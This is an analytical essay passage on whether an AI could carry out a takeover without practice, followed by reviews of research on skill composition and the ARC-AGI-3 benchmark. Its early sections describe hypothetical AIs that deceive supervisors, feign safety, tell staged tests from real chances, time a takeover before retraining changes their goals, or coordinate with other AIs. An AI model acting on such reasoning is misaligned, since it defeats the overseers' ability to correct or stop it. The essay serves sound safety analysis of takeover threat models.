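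MIRI compares the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers cannot fully reproduce a probe's journey on Earth, and they cannot reach the probe to repair it after launch. NASA lost contact with Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because fuel had leaked inside its pipes. In 1982, after the Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years, controllers sent it new software to protect its battery. The update overwrote the instructions for pointing its antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction. A plan that relies on fixing mistakes along the way can therefore fail if one of them removes the means of fixing it.

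MIRI accepts that engineers sometimes succeed the first time, when they have reliable tools and a theory that predicts well, but says that AI researchers have neither. The example of the bombs also suggests that people can do without a full test when they have such tools and theory.

### Whether an AI would face one too

If first attempts at projects that nobody can fully test tend to fail, an AI's first attempt at a takeover should tend to fail too. The AI would have one chance, in conditions it could not reproduce, against people who would try to stop it. Anyone who thinks people will probably fail at alignment for this reason needs to explain why an AI would do better.

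Carlsmith places people's first critical try at the first point when an AI would succeed if it tried to take over. Yudkowsky's argument therefore applies only once an AI is capable enough to overcome its lack of practice, so it can't show that the no-practice objection is wrong. If the objection is right about today's systems, the first critical try comes later. Carlsmith admits that there may be no exact point, only a series of AIs with better and better odds of success.

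Even with this symmetry, one side could still succeed. In a war for survival, both sides may get only one chance, and one of them usually wins. Germany's 1940 attack on France was a gamble its army could not repeat, and it worked, although the army had practised its methods in Poland the year before. An AI would only have to do better than its opponents, as argued in the reply to Ball.

An AI might also benefit from choosing when to act. Carlsmith points out that people may not know when their first critical try is happening. The AI would know when its own attempt began and could prepare beforehand. In Cotra's story, Alex lies and manipulates people when that raises its score, but takes care to appear safe and attempts a takeover only when it expects to succeed.

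But an AI might not be free to wait until it was ready. *Can the AI afford to wait* adds to titotal's list of dangers the possibility that further training could change an AI's goals, which the AI would consider a disaster. The AI would have to weigh how fast its goals were drifting against how fast its chances were improving, and the best time to act might come while it was still badly prepared. *Preparing for a warning shot* likewise suggests that an AI that expects its developers to retrain it might make a clumsy or partial attempt early.

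Commenters on *Can the AI afford to wait* disagreed about how well such an AI would choose when to act. One expected that some of the first AIs able to attempt a takeover would act too soon and others would wait too long, because their training had not taught them to judge this well. Another thought that any AI with more than about a 5% chance of success would already be quite rational. An early failure would help people only if they understood it. MIRI says in *Will there be warning shots?*, another part of the book's online companion, that such warnings are unlikely to be clear.

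Knowledge of the opponent may matter more than timing. Cotra expects Alex's training data to be full of information about people, so Alex would understand its human supervisors very well, much as a student learns how a professor's politics affect the marks. People know much less about AI; MIRI says developers design the process that produces a neural network but can't explain why the finished network makes a particular choice. An AI can draw on thousands of years of writing about human behaviour, while people have only a few years of experience with systems like it, and developers keep replacing those systems with different ones.

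This advantage has limits. An AI that knows what pleases its supervisors doesn't necessarily know what millions of frightened people would do in an emergency unlike any on record. People can also copy an AI, run it through the same situation a thousand times, and stage false opportunities to see what it does, but an AI can't do the same to humanity. It might see a real chance and be unable to tell it from a test. MIRI replies that the AI to worry about is one capable enough to tell the difference. That may be true eventually, but an AI would still need to be very confident in its judgment to risk everything on it.

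If no single AI could take over alone, several would have to act together, and they could not rehearse that any more than they could rehearse the rest of the plan. Carlsmith also describes a slower takeover in which many AIs seek power separately over a long period, without a shared plan, until people have lost control. The no-practice objection is weak in this case because each attempt could be small, some could fail without ending the process, and later AIs could learn from them. People would also get more chances to learn, because they would have time to notice one AI's attempt and recover from it before the next.

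## Whether skills learned separately combine without joint practice

An AI might master every step of a plan and still be unable to carry it out. The usual reply to the objection that an AI could not practise a takeover assumes this would seldom happen. Researchers can test this assumption by teaching a model skills one at a time and then giving it tasks that need several at once.

### Too many combinations to memorise

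*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tests whether language models can only rearrange text they have already seen, as some critics suspected. It uses a list of 101 language skills that have Wikipedia entries, such as metaphor, and a list of 100 uncommon topics, such as sewing. The test picks *k* skills and one topic at random, and the model has to write about the topic in at most *k* − 1 sentences, using all *k* skills.

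One assignment was to write a passage about duelling that contained a metaphor, some everyday physics, a self-serving bias (blaming your failures on circumstances) and a statistical syllogism (reasoning from most members of a group to one of them). GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, wrote a boast in which a duellist claims to be as sure to win as a dropped object is to fall, and to be able to lose only because the ground was uneven. When the researchers tried assignments of this size themselves, they needed more than seven minutes on average.

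There are about 79 million ways to choose five skills from 101, and almost 8 billion possible assignments when the topic also varies. Models train on tens of billions of sentences, so a given assignment may still have appeared in the training data. Yu and colleagues therefore estimated how many combinations those sentences would cover. They dropped the 17 most common skills and calculated that, on average, each remaining skill appears in at most 1.44% of sentences and each topic in at most 0.22%. If skills occur independently, 50 billion sentences should contain a given set of five skills and a topic about 0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50 billion ≈ 0.07 times. So no more than about 7 combinations in 100 would appear even once. GPT-4 earned full marks on 12 in 100, so at least five of those 12 would have been new even if it had copied every combination it could have seen.

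The estimate is uncertain. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training text, so Yu and colleagues used a public collection instead, and they checked independence only for pairs of skills. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (Zhao, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) puts the share at 11% for a collection of 2 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which leaves almost no margin. The result for six skills is more convincing because GPT-4 earned full marks 8% of the time but, by the original estimate, could have seen only 0.1% of those combinations.

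In this hardest version of the test, GPT-4 scored 95% with two skills, 66% with three, 48% with four and 12% with five. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, scored 40% with two skills, 4% with three and zero with four. These scores count the best of three attempts, and the models could revise each attempt. Unlike the skills in a composite task, the skills tested here hardly depend on one another, since a writer can add a metaphor without first finishing the syllogism.

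### Practising the combining itself

Zhao and colleagues asked whether smaller models could learn from examples to combine skills. They trained LLaMA-2-13B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct to imitate about 14,000 passages by GPT-4 that each used one, two or three skills. The passages with two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical ones. Other skills, such as logical reasoning, appeared only in single-skill passages, so the researchers could later test how well the models combined them.

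Training only on single-skill passages raised LLaMA's score on single literary and rhetorical skills from 52% to 87%, but its score on pairs of them went from 17% to 15%. With the same training, Mistral's score on pairs rose from 18% to 43%. When the training also included pairs and triples, scores on sets of three reserved skills, which the models had never seen together, rose from 4% to 37% for LLaMA and from 8% to 49% for Mistral. Neither model had practised combining more than three skills, but Mistral still improved from 1% to 26% on sets of four reserved skills and from 1% to 13% on sets of five. LLaMA reached only 9% and 2%.

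The models had therefore learned something about combining skills in general, not just particular combinations. The improvement depended on how many skills the training passages combined. On sets of four skills, LLaMA scored 11% after training on 8,000 passages, about 2,000 of which combined three skills, and 1% after training on about 10,000 passages, none of which combined three. Zhao and colleagues caution that all these skills are closely related.

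Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, ran a stricter experiment in which the steps do depend on one another, so a mistake in the first spoils the second. They wrote 25 functions that alter a string of letters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16 so that no model could guess what a function did from its name. One function removes the vowels and another doubles every letter. Applied in that order, they turn "planet" into "plnt" and then into "ppllnntt".

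The researchers first taught the functions one at a time to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. They showed it the definitions while it wrote out solutions, then trained it on its correct solutions with the definitions removed, so it had to remember what each name meant. Next, they trained it using RL with some of the functions, rewarding only a correct final string. They then tested the model on compositions of the functions they had left out of RL.

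RL on single functions raised the model's accuracy on single functions to about 90%, but its accuracy stayed below 25% on pairs and was close to zero on three or more. After RL on pairs, the model solved 64% of new pairs. Its accuracy also rose from 5% to about 30% on three functions and from 1% to 15% on four, though it had never practised anything longer than a pair. A copy trained to imitate correct solutions to the same pairs solved only 15% of new pairs and never more than 2.6% of problems with three functions.

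RL on pairs also changed the kind of mistake the model made. Before it, more than half of the model's answers to three-function problems ignored the composition, for instance by working out only one of the functions. Afterwards none did. The model had learned the procedure, and its most common error was getting a single function wrong. Such errors compound as functions are added. If the model had an independent 80% chance of getting each function right, it would solve 64% of pairs, 51% of triples and 41% of four-function problems. Its real accuracy fell much faster than that, perhaps partly because some functions make the string longer.

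Some of the skill at combining also carried over to Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18. A model that knew the basics of Countdown solved about 17% of three-number problems, and 35% with added practice at composing string functions. Even with that practice, it still solved only about 6% of four-number problems. A model that had practised composing string functions but had never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

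Other experiments have given conflicting results about how much help a model needs before it can combine skills. *OMEGA* (2025) used RL to teach models separate mathematical skills. They often scored above 69% on each skill, but in almost all cases they failed at problems that needed two together. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this happened because the training never rewarded combining skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) did reward it, by running RL on chains of three to five algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. The model could already solve the individual problems, but RL improved its performance only if it had first imitated solutions to two-problem chains.

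That last result is hard to reconcile with Yuan's, because Yuan's model needed no worked examples of pairs. The difficulty of the first composed problems may explain the difference. A model can sometimes get a pair right by luck, and RL can reinforce those successes. If the model almost never completes a chain of three, RL has few successes to reinforce, as the calculation by Mehta and colleagues showed.

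Researchers also dispute whether RL teaches models to combine skills or only makes them quicker to find answers they could already produce. If it only made them quicker, a model without RL training should catch up when it gets many more tries. But in Yuan's experiment, the advantage of RL on five-function problems grew from 4 percentage points with one try to about 25 with a thousand. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a similar result for a model that rewrites strings of symbols. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* argues that compositional generalization explains why RL helps models with unfamiliar arrangements of familiar steps.

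### Practising steps and practising whole tasks

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares practice on single steps with practice on whole tasks. It represents each task as a dependency graph. Each point is one use of a skill, and an arrow between two points means that the second needs the first one's result. The arrows never form a loop, and the last point gives the final answer.

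In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested language models on tasks such as multiplying whole numbers, and drew the calculations as graphs. They found that the models' accuracy can fall as the graph becomes more complex. Multiplying two three-digit numbers by the usual school method takes nine single-digit multiplications, while two five-digit numbers take twenty-five, and every result has to go in the right column.

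He and colleagues distinguish three levels of composition:

- **Single-skill chain.** The model uses one skill again and again, each time on the previous result. The difficulty is staying correct for a long time.
- **Multi-skill chain.** The steps still form a line, but the model has to switch between skills, and each skill has to work on what another one produced.
- **Branch-merge graph.** One result feeds several later steps, or one step needs several earlier results. A wedding caterer uses the guest list to plan both the menu and the seating, and needs both to plan the serving. The model has to find and combine results from different branches, some of which it produced long before.

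The experiments used five common ways of organising data in a computer, such as lists. In a single-step problem, the model might have to insert 4 into the list [1, 2, 3] just before the 3, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A whole task might follow this with two more steps, deleting the first number and then inserting 5 after the new first number. The model is scored only on the final list, [2, 5, 4, 3]. He and colleagues used RL to train two copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, for the same number of rounds, one on single steps and the other on whole tasks. The training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and the test problems went up to 30.

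The copy that practised single steps improved at them, but not reliably at whole tasks. The copy that practised whole tasks improved at those and generally matched the first copy on single steps. Single-step practice helped a little with whole tasks when insertion was the only skill, but little or not at all when the tasks mixed insertions and deletions, and two other small models showed the same pattern.

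The gap was widest for the branch-merge task, which involved splitting a list of numbers into smaller and smaller pieces, summarising each piece and then merging the summaries. Every copy was nearly perfect at the separate steps. But on the full task, the accuracy of the copy trained on steps soon fell to almost zero as the lists got longer. The copy trained on full tasks did much better, though its accuracy also dropped sharply.

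The second copy practised the skills more often in the same number of rounds, because each whole task contains many steps. This may weaken the comparison, but it can't explain the branch-merge result, since both copies had already mastered the steps.

Practice on whole tasks helped only modestly when a new task needed an unfamiliar skill, such as sorting points in two dimensions after practice in one. He and colleagues also ran a small trial closer to real work, in which a model had to turn a user's request into calls to other software. Practice on requests that needed one call transferred poorly to requests that needed several. The rest of the evidence comes from artificial problems with exact answers, and from models with 4 to 8 billion weights, far smaller than the leading ones. The *Skill-Mix* scores suggest that a stronger model may combine skills that a weaker one cannot.

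### How a small error rate can ruin a long task

He and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how often a model that is good at single steps will fail at the whole task:

Pr[failure] ≤ C_T(q) × ε_atom

Pr[failure] is the probability that the final answer is wrong, and T is the number of steps. The letter q stands for the mix of situations in the single-step training, where a situation is a skill together with its input. ε_atom is the model's average error rate over that mix.

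C_T(q) measures how well the training covers the whole task. The ratio for each situation is the average number of times a run without mistakes would meet it, divided by its share of the training. C_T(q) is the largest of these ratios, so it is large when some situation is common in the whole task but rare in training. It can never be smaller than T, because the average counts add up to T and the shares add up to 1.

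The proof adds up the chances of a mistake at each step. A wrong final answer requires at least one mistake, so the probability of failure can't exceed this sum. Each situation contributes the number of times it comes up multiplied by the model's error rate in it. No situation comes up more than C_T(q) times its share of the training, so the sum can't exceed C_T(q) times the average error rate in training.

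Suppose a model gets 0.5% of its practice steps wrong and then faces a task with 100 steps. Twenty of these are handovers, where one skill has to work on another skill's output, and the other 80 are ordinary. For simplicity, suppose the handovers are all alike, and so are the ordinary steps.

If handovers also make up 20% of the training, coverage is as good as it can be. The ratio is 20 ÷ 0.20 = 100 for handovers and 80 ÷ 0.80 = 100 for ordinary steps, so C_T(q) is 100 and the model fails at most 100 × 0.005 = 50% of the time. If its errors are independent and equally likely at every step, it fails 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39% of the time.

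Now suppose that handovers made up only 1% of the training. Their ratio is 20 ÷ 0.01 = 2,000, and the limit becomes 2,000 × 0.005 = 10. Since a probability can't exceed 1 anyway, the formula no longer guarantees anything. A model that was perfect at ordinary steps but got half of all handovers wrong would still have an average error of 0.5% in training, so its average score wouldn't distinguish it from the first model. But to complete the task it would have to get twenty handovers right in a row, which would happen about once in a million attempts.

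The formula is too optimistic in assuming that a model's chance of a mistake depends only on the immediate situation, because a long task can also confuse a model at a step it would normally get right. It is too pessimistic about an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes, because it treats the first mistake as failure of the whole task. It gives no guarantee for some branch-merge tasks, because several different steps can be ready at once and the model has to choose one. Single-step practice never includes that choice, so even a model that was perfect at every step might fail.

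A model can more easily learn single steps by practising whole tasks than learn whole tasks by practising single steps. If a mistake at the first step always spoils the final answer, a model that rarely fails at whole tasks must rarely fail at their first steps.

All this counts against the simplest reply to the no-practice objection, that an AI able to do each step can carry out the whole plan. The AI would also need experience of those steps under the conditions the plan creates, including where one kind of work has to build on another.

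### Dividing a new task into familiar pieces

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, get more encouraging results by changing the harness. With an ordinary harness, the text the model reads grows during a long task and can end up unlike anything in the model's training. Zhang and colleagues use a recursive language model, which despite its name is a kind of harness that keeps the long material in storage outside the model. The main copy of the model writes short programs that cut the material into pieces, send them to fresh copies and store the answers.

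The purpose is to keep the work "locally in-distribution", meaning that each call to the model contains something it can handle, even though the task as a whole is new. Suppose the model has to sort a long list of questions by type and then count each type. If it has learned to send out the questions in small batches, it can handle a list eight times as long by sending out more batches, without any single copy receiving the whole list.

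Zhang and colleagues define "in-distribution" loosely, counting any input to which a model can reasonably respond, even if the training contained nothing similar. Calling an input in-distribution in this sense comes close to restating that the model succeeds, but they also gathered some separate evidence. On the sorting task, the copies labelled their pieces about as accurately when the list was long as when it was short. The main copy's programs for long tasks often resembled its successful programs from training.

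In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues used RL to train Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a mid-sized model, on short versions of six tasks. They then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. The table gives scores out of 1 on the long versions, after training on a mixture of all six short tasks. The last column gives scores for the same model trained without the harness, so it had to read everything itself.

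| Task | Training length (tokens) | Test length (tokens) | With harness, before training | With harness, after | Without harness, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding passages in a long text (MRCRv2) | 32,000–64,000 | 2–4 million | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Following links in a network (GraphWalks) | up to 128,000 | 256,000–1 million | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| Mixed questions about documents (LongBench-Pro) | 32,000 | 256,000 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
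| Labelling and counting (OOLONG) | 32,000 | 256,000 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Finding related pairs of records (OOLONG-Pairs) | 8,000 | 32,000 | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Choosing the best of many answers (Ada-LEval) | 8,000 | 128,000 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.36 |

The two highest scores came on tasks where a short program can find a passage or follow a link in a text of any length, so the longer test adds little difficulty once the model has written the program. A version of the harness that could run programs but not call fresh copies of the model scored 0.56 and 0.84 on those tasks after training. It scored zero on OOLONG, where labelling each question requires understanding it. The improvement on OOLONG is therefore better evidence than the two highest scores that the model had learned to combine its own abilities.

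Even there, the tasks were harder mostly because they required more of the same work. Park, Kaur and Arora warn in *How does RL induce skill composition?* that researchers often confuse compositional generalization with handling longer problems. Zhang and colleagues address this with a second experiment that changed the subject but kept the general method. One model practised sorting questions by type and then had to detect spam. Another practised finding texts with a similar writing style and then had to find similar mathematics problems. A third went from opinions on Twitter to errors in chatbot transcripts. In all three cases, the recursive language model transferred what it had learned better than the other harnesses or the model alone.

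Transfer was much weaker when the new tasks needed a different way of dividing the work. Zhang and colleagues took models trained on the six short tasks and tested them on eight harder benchmarks, scored out of 100. Training raised Qwen3-30B's average from 15.3 to 22.3, but the untrained model had scored 22.6 without any harness. The average for Qwen3.8-27B, a newer and stronger model, rose only from 46.1 to 48.5, and its scores fell slightly on three benchmarks.

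To improve on this, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, separate examples from each benchmark and records of earlier attempts. Claude worked out how to divide each kind of task and built artificial practice tasks that the same method would solve. After Qwen3.8-27B imitated solutions to these, its average reached 58.5. Qwen had not practised on the test questions, but Claude, a more capable AI, had studied the same kinds of question and prepared the practice tasks. An AI facing an unprecedented task would have to work out the right way to divide it on its own.

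Skill at dividing up a task may improve with general ability. Before this extra training, Qwen3.8-27B scored 46.1 with the recursive harness and 30.5 without it, whereas the weaker Qwen3-30B scored lower with the harness than without it. However, this comparison covers only two models, which differ in many ways.

The experiment most like carrying out a plan linked four tasks, so that the model had to solve each one to receive the next. Zhang and colleagues chose from 87 tasks that the specially trained Qwen3.8-27B solved 97.5% of the time when given them separately. If linking the tasks made no difference, the model should have completed all four about 0.975⁴ ≈ 90% of the time, or more because it had two tries at each, but it did so only 55% of the time. The 97.5% is probably a little too high, because the researchers picked tasks the model had already solved, but that is unlikely to explain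 the whole gap.

The model had worked through all four tasks in one increasingly long session, although the harness allowed it to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy. Hinting that it should hand tasks over lowered its success rate to 47%, and training it on artificial examples of handovers raised the rate to 78%. So the model could do every task and could have kept them separate, but it still needed practice at handing them over.

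### Plans whose parts affect one another

The results of He and Zhang are compatible. The model that failed in He's experiment had practised only isolated steps. Zhang's model had practised short but complete tasks, so it had also practised dividing them into steps. In both studies, practice on small whole tasks helped with larger ones.

The harness can also reduce the problem that the formula describes. It makes a strange situation more like a familiar one, which improves coverage, and it stores results so that the model doesn't have to remember them. It can't remove the risk that comes from having many steps. That risk matters less for counting, where one wrong label among a thousand hardly changes the total, than for a chain of steps, where one wrong result early on can spoil everything that follows.

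Dividing a task works best when its parts have little effect on one another. A homeowner can hire one firm for the roof and another for the garden, but a kitchen is harder to divide. If she moves the sink, the new pipes may rule out the floor she has ordered, and a different floor may leave too little money for the cupboards. Each worker could carry out his instructions very well and the kitchen could still be a mess. She has to see the connections, tell each worker what he needs to know and sometimes reverse an earlier decision. In Zhang's harness, the main copy of the model is responsible for all of this.

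The branch-merge task is closer to a plan of this kind, but it is still too simple. He's graphs contain no loops, so a later step never gives the model a reason to change an earlier one. A takeover would probably involve many loops, partly because people would react to it. An AI's success at sorting a very long list is therefore weak evidence about whether it could manage a takeover.

But an AI could practise managing connected parts without practising a takeover. In a large software project, a change to one component often breaks another, and the programmer has to revise the first. AI developers already train models on whole programming tasks, and these experiments suggest that such practice helps more than practising each step separately. How far it would carry over depends on how closely the connections resemble those in a takeover, and a programming project, unlike a takeover, has no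 opponents.

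## How agents fare in environments they have never seen

The models in those experiments knew what they had to do. In an unfamiliar environment, an AI would first have to find out how things work and what to aim for. If the no-practice objection is right, it would probably need many attempts. The best test of this so far is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of general intelligence, released it in March 2026, when the leading AI models scored below 1%. By September one model had scored 99.9%.

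### Games without instructions

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The game does not advance while the player thinks. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to win. According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), an AI receives a short prompt telling it only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win and how to submit a move.

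ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game in which one key turns a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to discover both effects, notice a pattern in the top left corner, and guess that the aim is to reproduce it by turning the container the right way before dipping it.

The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make every game different from the others. They checked this by asking whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If so, the games were probably too similar.

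Each game has at least six levels. The first is a tutorial easy enough that random key presses sometimes win it. Later levels require the player to combine what it learned in earlier ones, so the games test compositional generalization as well as discovery. Random play is unlikely to beat these later levels, because the designers tested the games with a million random moves and required that those moves beat no level after the first.

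The foundation has published 25 of the games. It keeps the other 110 hidden, half to test companies' models and half for a competition. The hidden games are harder and mostly use different rules.

### How the score compares AI with people

The score depends on how many moves the AI makes compared with people playing the same game for the first time. For each level the AI completes:

level score = (h ÷ a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

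Here *a* is the AI's number of moves and *h* is the median number among the people who completed that level. If people need 10 moves, an AI that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Thinking between moves does not lower the score.

Later levels count for more. The score for a game with *n* levels is:

game score = (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × Sₙ) ÷ (1 + 2 + … + n)

S₁ is the score for the first level, S₂ for the second and so on, with zero for any level the AI doesn't complete. Suppose an AI completes the first four levels of a six-level game, using twice as many moves as people on each. It scores 0.25 on each of those levels, so its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) × 0.25 ÷ 21, or about 12%, although it finished two-thirds of the levels. Under a further rule, very efficient early levels can't make up for unfinished ones. The final result is the average over all games.

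The foundation paid members of the public to come to a testing centre in San Francisco and play the games. They had one attempt at each game, though they could restart a level. The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, which means that at least two people finished each one. People finished the public games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, according to the figures in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. All ten players of one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. An AI that scores 100% has therefore matched the people who succeeded and done better than the average player.

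### From below 1% to 100%

At launch, the best score on the hidden games was 0.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize then examined 160 replays of two slightly later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models often identified what a single move did but couldn't turn that into a usable rule. In the painting game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its sixth move that one key turned the container and another applied paint, but it never combined the two. GPT-5.5 mistook another game for the arcade game Breakout.

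A learner that succeeds by luck can take the wrong lesson from practice, and this sometimes happened to the models. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 moves while misunderstanding what a click did. The second level required the correct rule, but the model kept relying on its mistaken one and never recovered.

By July, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached about 1.5% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of Sol's low score to the harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again after each move. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

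OpenAI's researchers changed both settings. They kept the reasoning and had the system summarise old material instead of discarding it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted the change. He thinks general settings available to every customer are fair but a harness built for the benchmark is not, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 had already scored 30.2% without OpenAI's settings.

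In September the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the hidden games in two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to write. The other, which the foundation calls a provider adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and summarises long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports further results, which the foundation released on 4 December.

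| Model | Results released | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

The gap between the columns has caused some argument. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the lower score as the one that describes Astra itself, which is reasonable for comparing models from different companies. The higher score is more relevant to the no-practice objection, though, because even a person would play badly if she forgot her reasoning after every move, and an AI acting in the world would normally keep its memory.

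The provider adapter also differs from harnesses that people design around particular games. When the foundation tested one such harness, from Duke University, with Claude Opus 4.6, the model's score rose from zero to 97.1% in a variant of one game but stayed at zero in another game. NVIDIA (2026) later raised Claude Opus 5's score from about 30% to 100% by adding memory, tools and a supervising program, but only on the public games. Because anyone can study those games beforehand, the foundation does not count public scores as progress.

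### Rules written in shorthand

GPT-6 Astra beat the median person on 96% of levels when run with the provider adapter at its highest reasoning setting, and it made 51.7% fewer moves per level on average (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*).

ARC Prize attributes much of this to the way Astra took notes. Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning moves. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, reproduces ARC Prize's example from a game with a rotating hub and parts of adjustable length. Astra recorded the level, the hub's direction and the length of each part in one short line, and listed what each control did.

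A player with good rules needs fewer moves because it can predict what a move will do without making it. It can consider several routes to the goal and play only the one that should work. The models failed to do this in the spring.

Some harnesses require this way of working. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what had happened so far and then use it to plan. Retrodict, another system on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, doesn't let an agent act on a theory until the theory correctly reproduces every earlier move. It scored 99.9% on the public games.

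An agent that works like this rehearses in a simulator it has built from a small number of real moves. This seriously weakens the assumption that practice must happen in the real environment. The method works so well here partly because the games are small and always respond to the same move in the same way, so a correct rule gives an exact prediction. Rules about how an economy or a crowd behaves would be much less exact, and an agent that used them to plan too far ahead would go wrong.

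More thinking also replaced some trial and error. In the standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at its medium reasoning setting and 62.7% at the highest. The test cost less at the highest setting, about $26,000 instead of $48,000, because Astra needed fewer moves. With the provider adapter, the reasoning setting made almost no difference.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised language models, had argued for years that AI needs explicit models of the world, and he was pleased to see one in use. But he doesn't know how robust the ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended tasks outside games.

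### Practice inside the game

Astra had never seen the hidden games, but it could practise each one while playing it. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains that a player who loses a level can restart it, which counts as a single move. The player keeps what it has learned and the levels it has completed. Each level also prepares the player for the next, so by the fifth level of a game, an agent has already practised on four easier versions of the task.

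So the results are better evidence that AI can learn quickly than that it can succeed without practice. They might be some evidence of the second, because an agent that makes half as many moves as a person has little room for failed attempts. But the score doesn't distinguish a level the agent won on its first attempt from one it lost early and then replayed well. The number of levels Astra completed without ever losing would be more informative for the no-practice objection.

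The games also make learning easy in ways that a takeover would not. The player sees the new state of the grid immediately after every move. Some shapes may behave as if they had goals, but nobody watches the player and invents new defences. A bad move lowers the score only slightly and the player can try something else, whereas a mistake during a takeover could lead people to stop the AI before it could try again.

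According to Buntz, ARC Prize itself similarly cautions that a nearly perfect score on such limited, predictable games does not prove that an AI has general intelligence.

### Whether the games were really new

Developers could have trained their models on thousands of games like these. The foundation believes something similar happened with its two earlier benchmarks, which were puzzles on coloured grids. A company can have a model invent more puzzles of the same kind, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, and it can repeat this millions of times. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's code for colours, in which 3 means green and 6 means magenta, although neither the code nor the benchmark appeared in the prompt.

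ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for, because its hidden games differ by design from the public ones. But companies had 25 public games to imitate, and more than five months passed between the benchmark's launch and the publication of Astra's results. Marcus complains that outsiders know little about how Astra works, so they can't rule out such preparation.

The competition results show that a system prepared specially for these games can score high without general ability. Tufa Labs won with 72.56% on hidden games, using a system that runs offline and whose code is public. Astra, a general model, scored lower in the standard harness, though on a different hidden set.

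There is a little evidence from outside the benchmark. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training cutoff. But the game is a sequel, so the model had probably read a lot about the first one.

If developers did train Astra on similar games, the results would mean something different but would still have some value. Astra would have practised exploring a strange grid and writing down its rules, but the rules of each hidden game would still have been new to it. That would support the objection's first premise, that skills come from practice. It would also weaken the third, because the practised skill would be learning, which is useful in situations that nobody has rehearsed. How useful depends on whether a method learned on small grids also works in environments that look nothing like them, which ARC-AGI-3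 can't measure.

### How much experience an AI needs

Inside a new ARC-AGI-3 game, the best models now learn from fewer moves than most successful human players. This is an exception to the common view that AI needs far more experience than a person to learn the same thing, as AlphaZero did when it played millions of games to learn chess.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the people. They earned $5 for each game they solved and nothing for saving moves, and the foundation asked them to stop after about 20 minutes, so it was sensible to press a key just to see what happened. Astra had no time limit, and its best run cost about $340 per game in computing.

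Counting moves and ignoring thought is, however, the right method for assessing the no-practice objection. People might notice an AI's experiments in the world, and some would have effects it couldn't undo. Thinking is private and has neither problem. For the objection to hold, it is therefore most important to rule out an AI that needs a lot of thought but few experiments.

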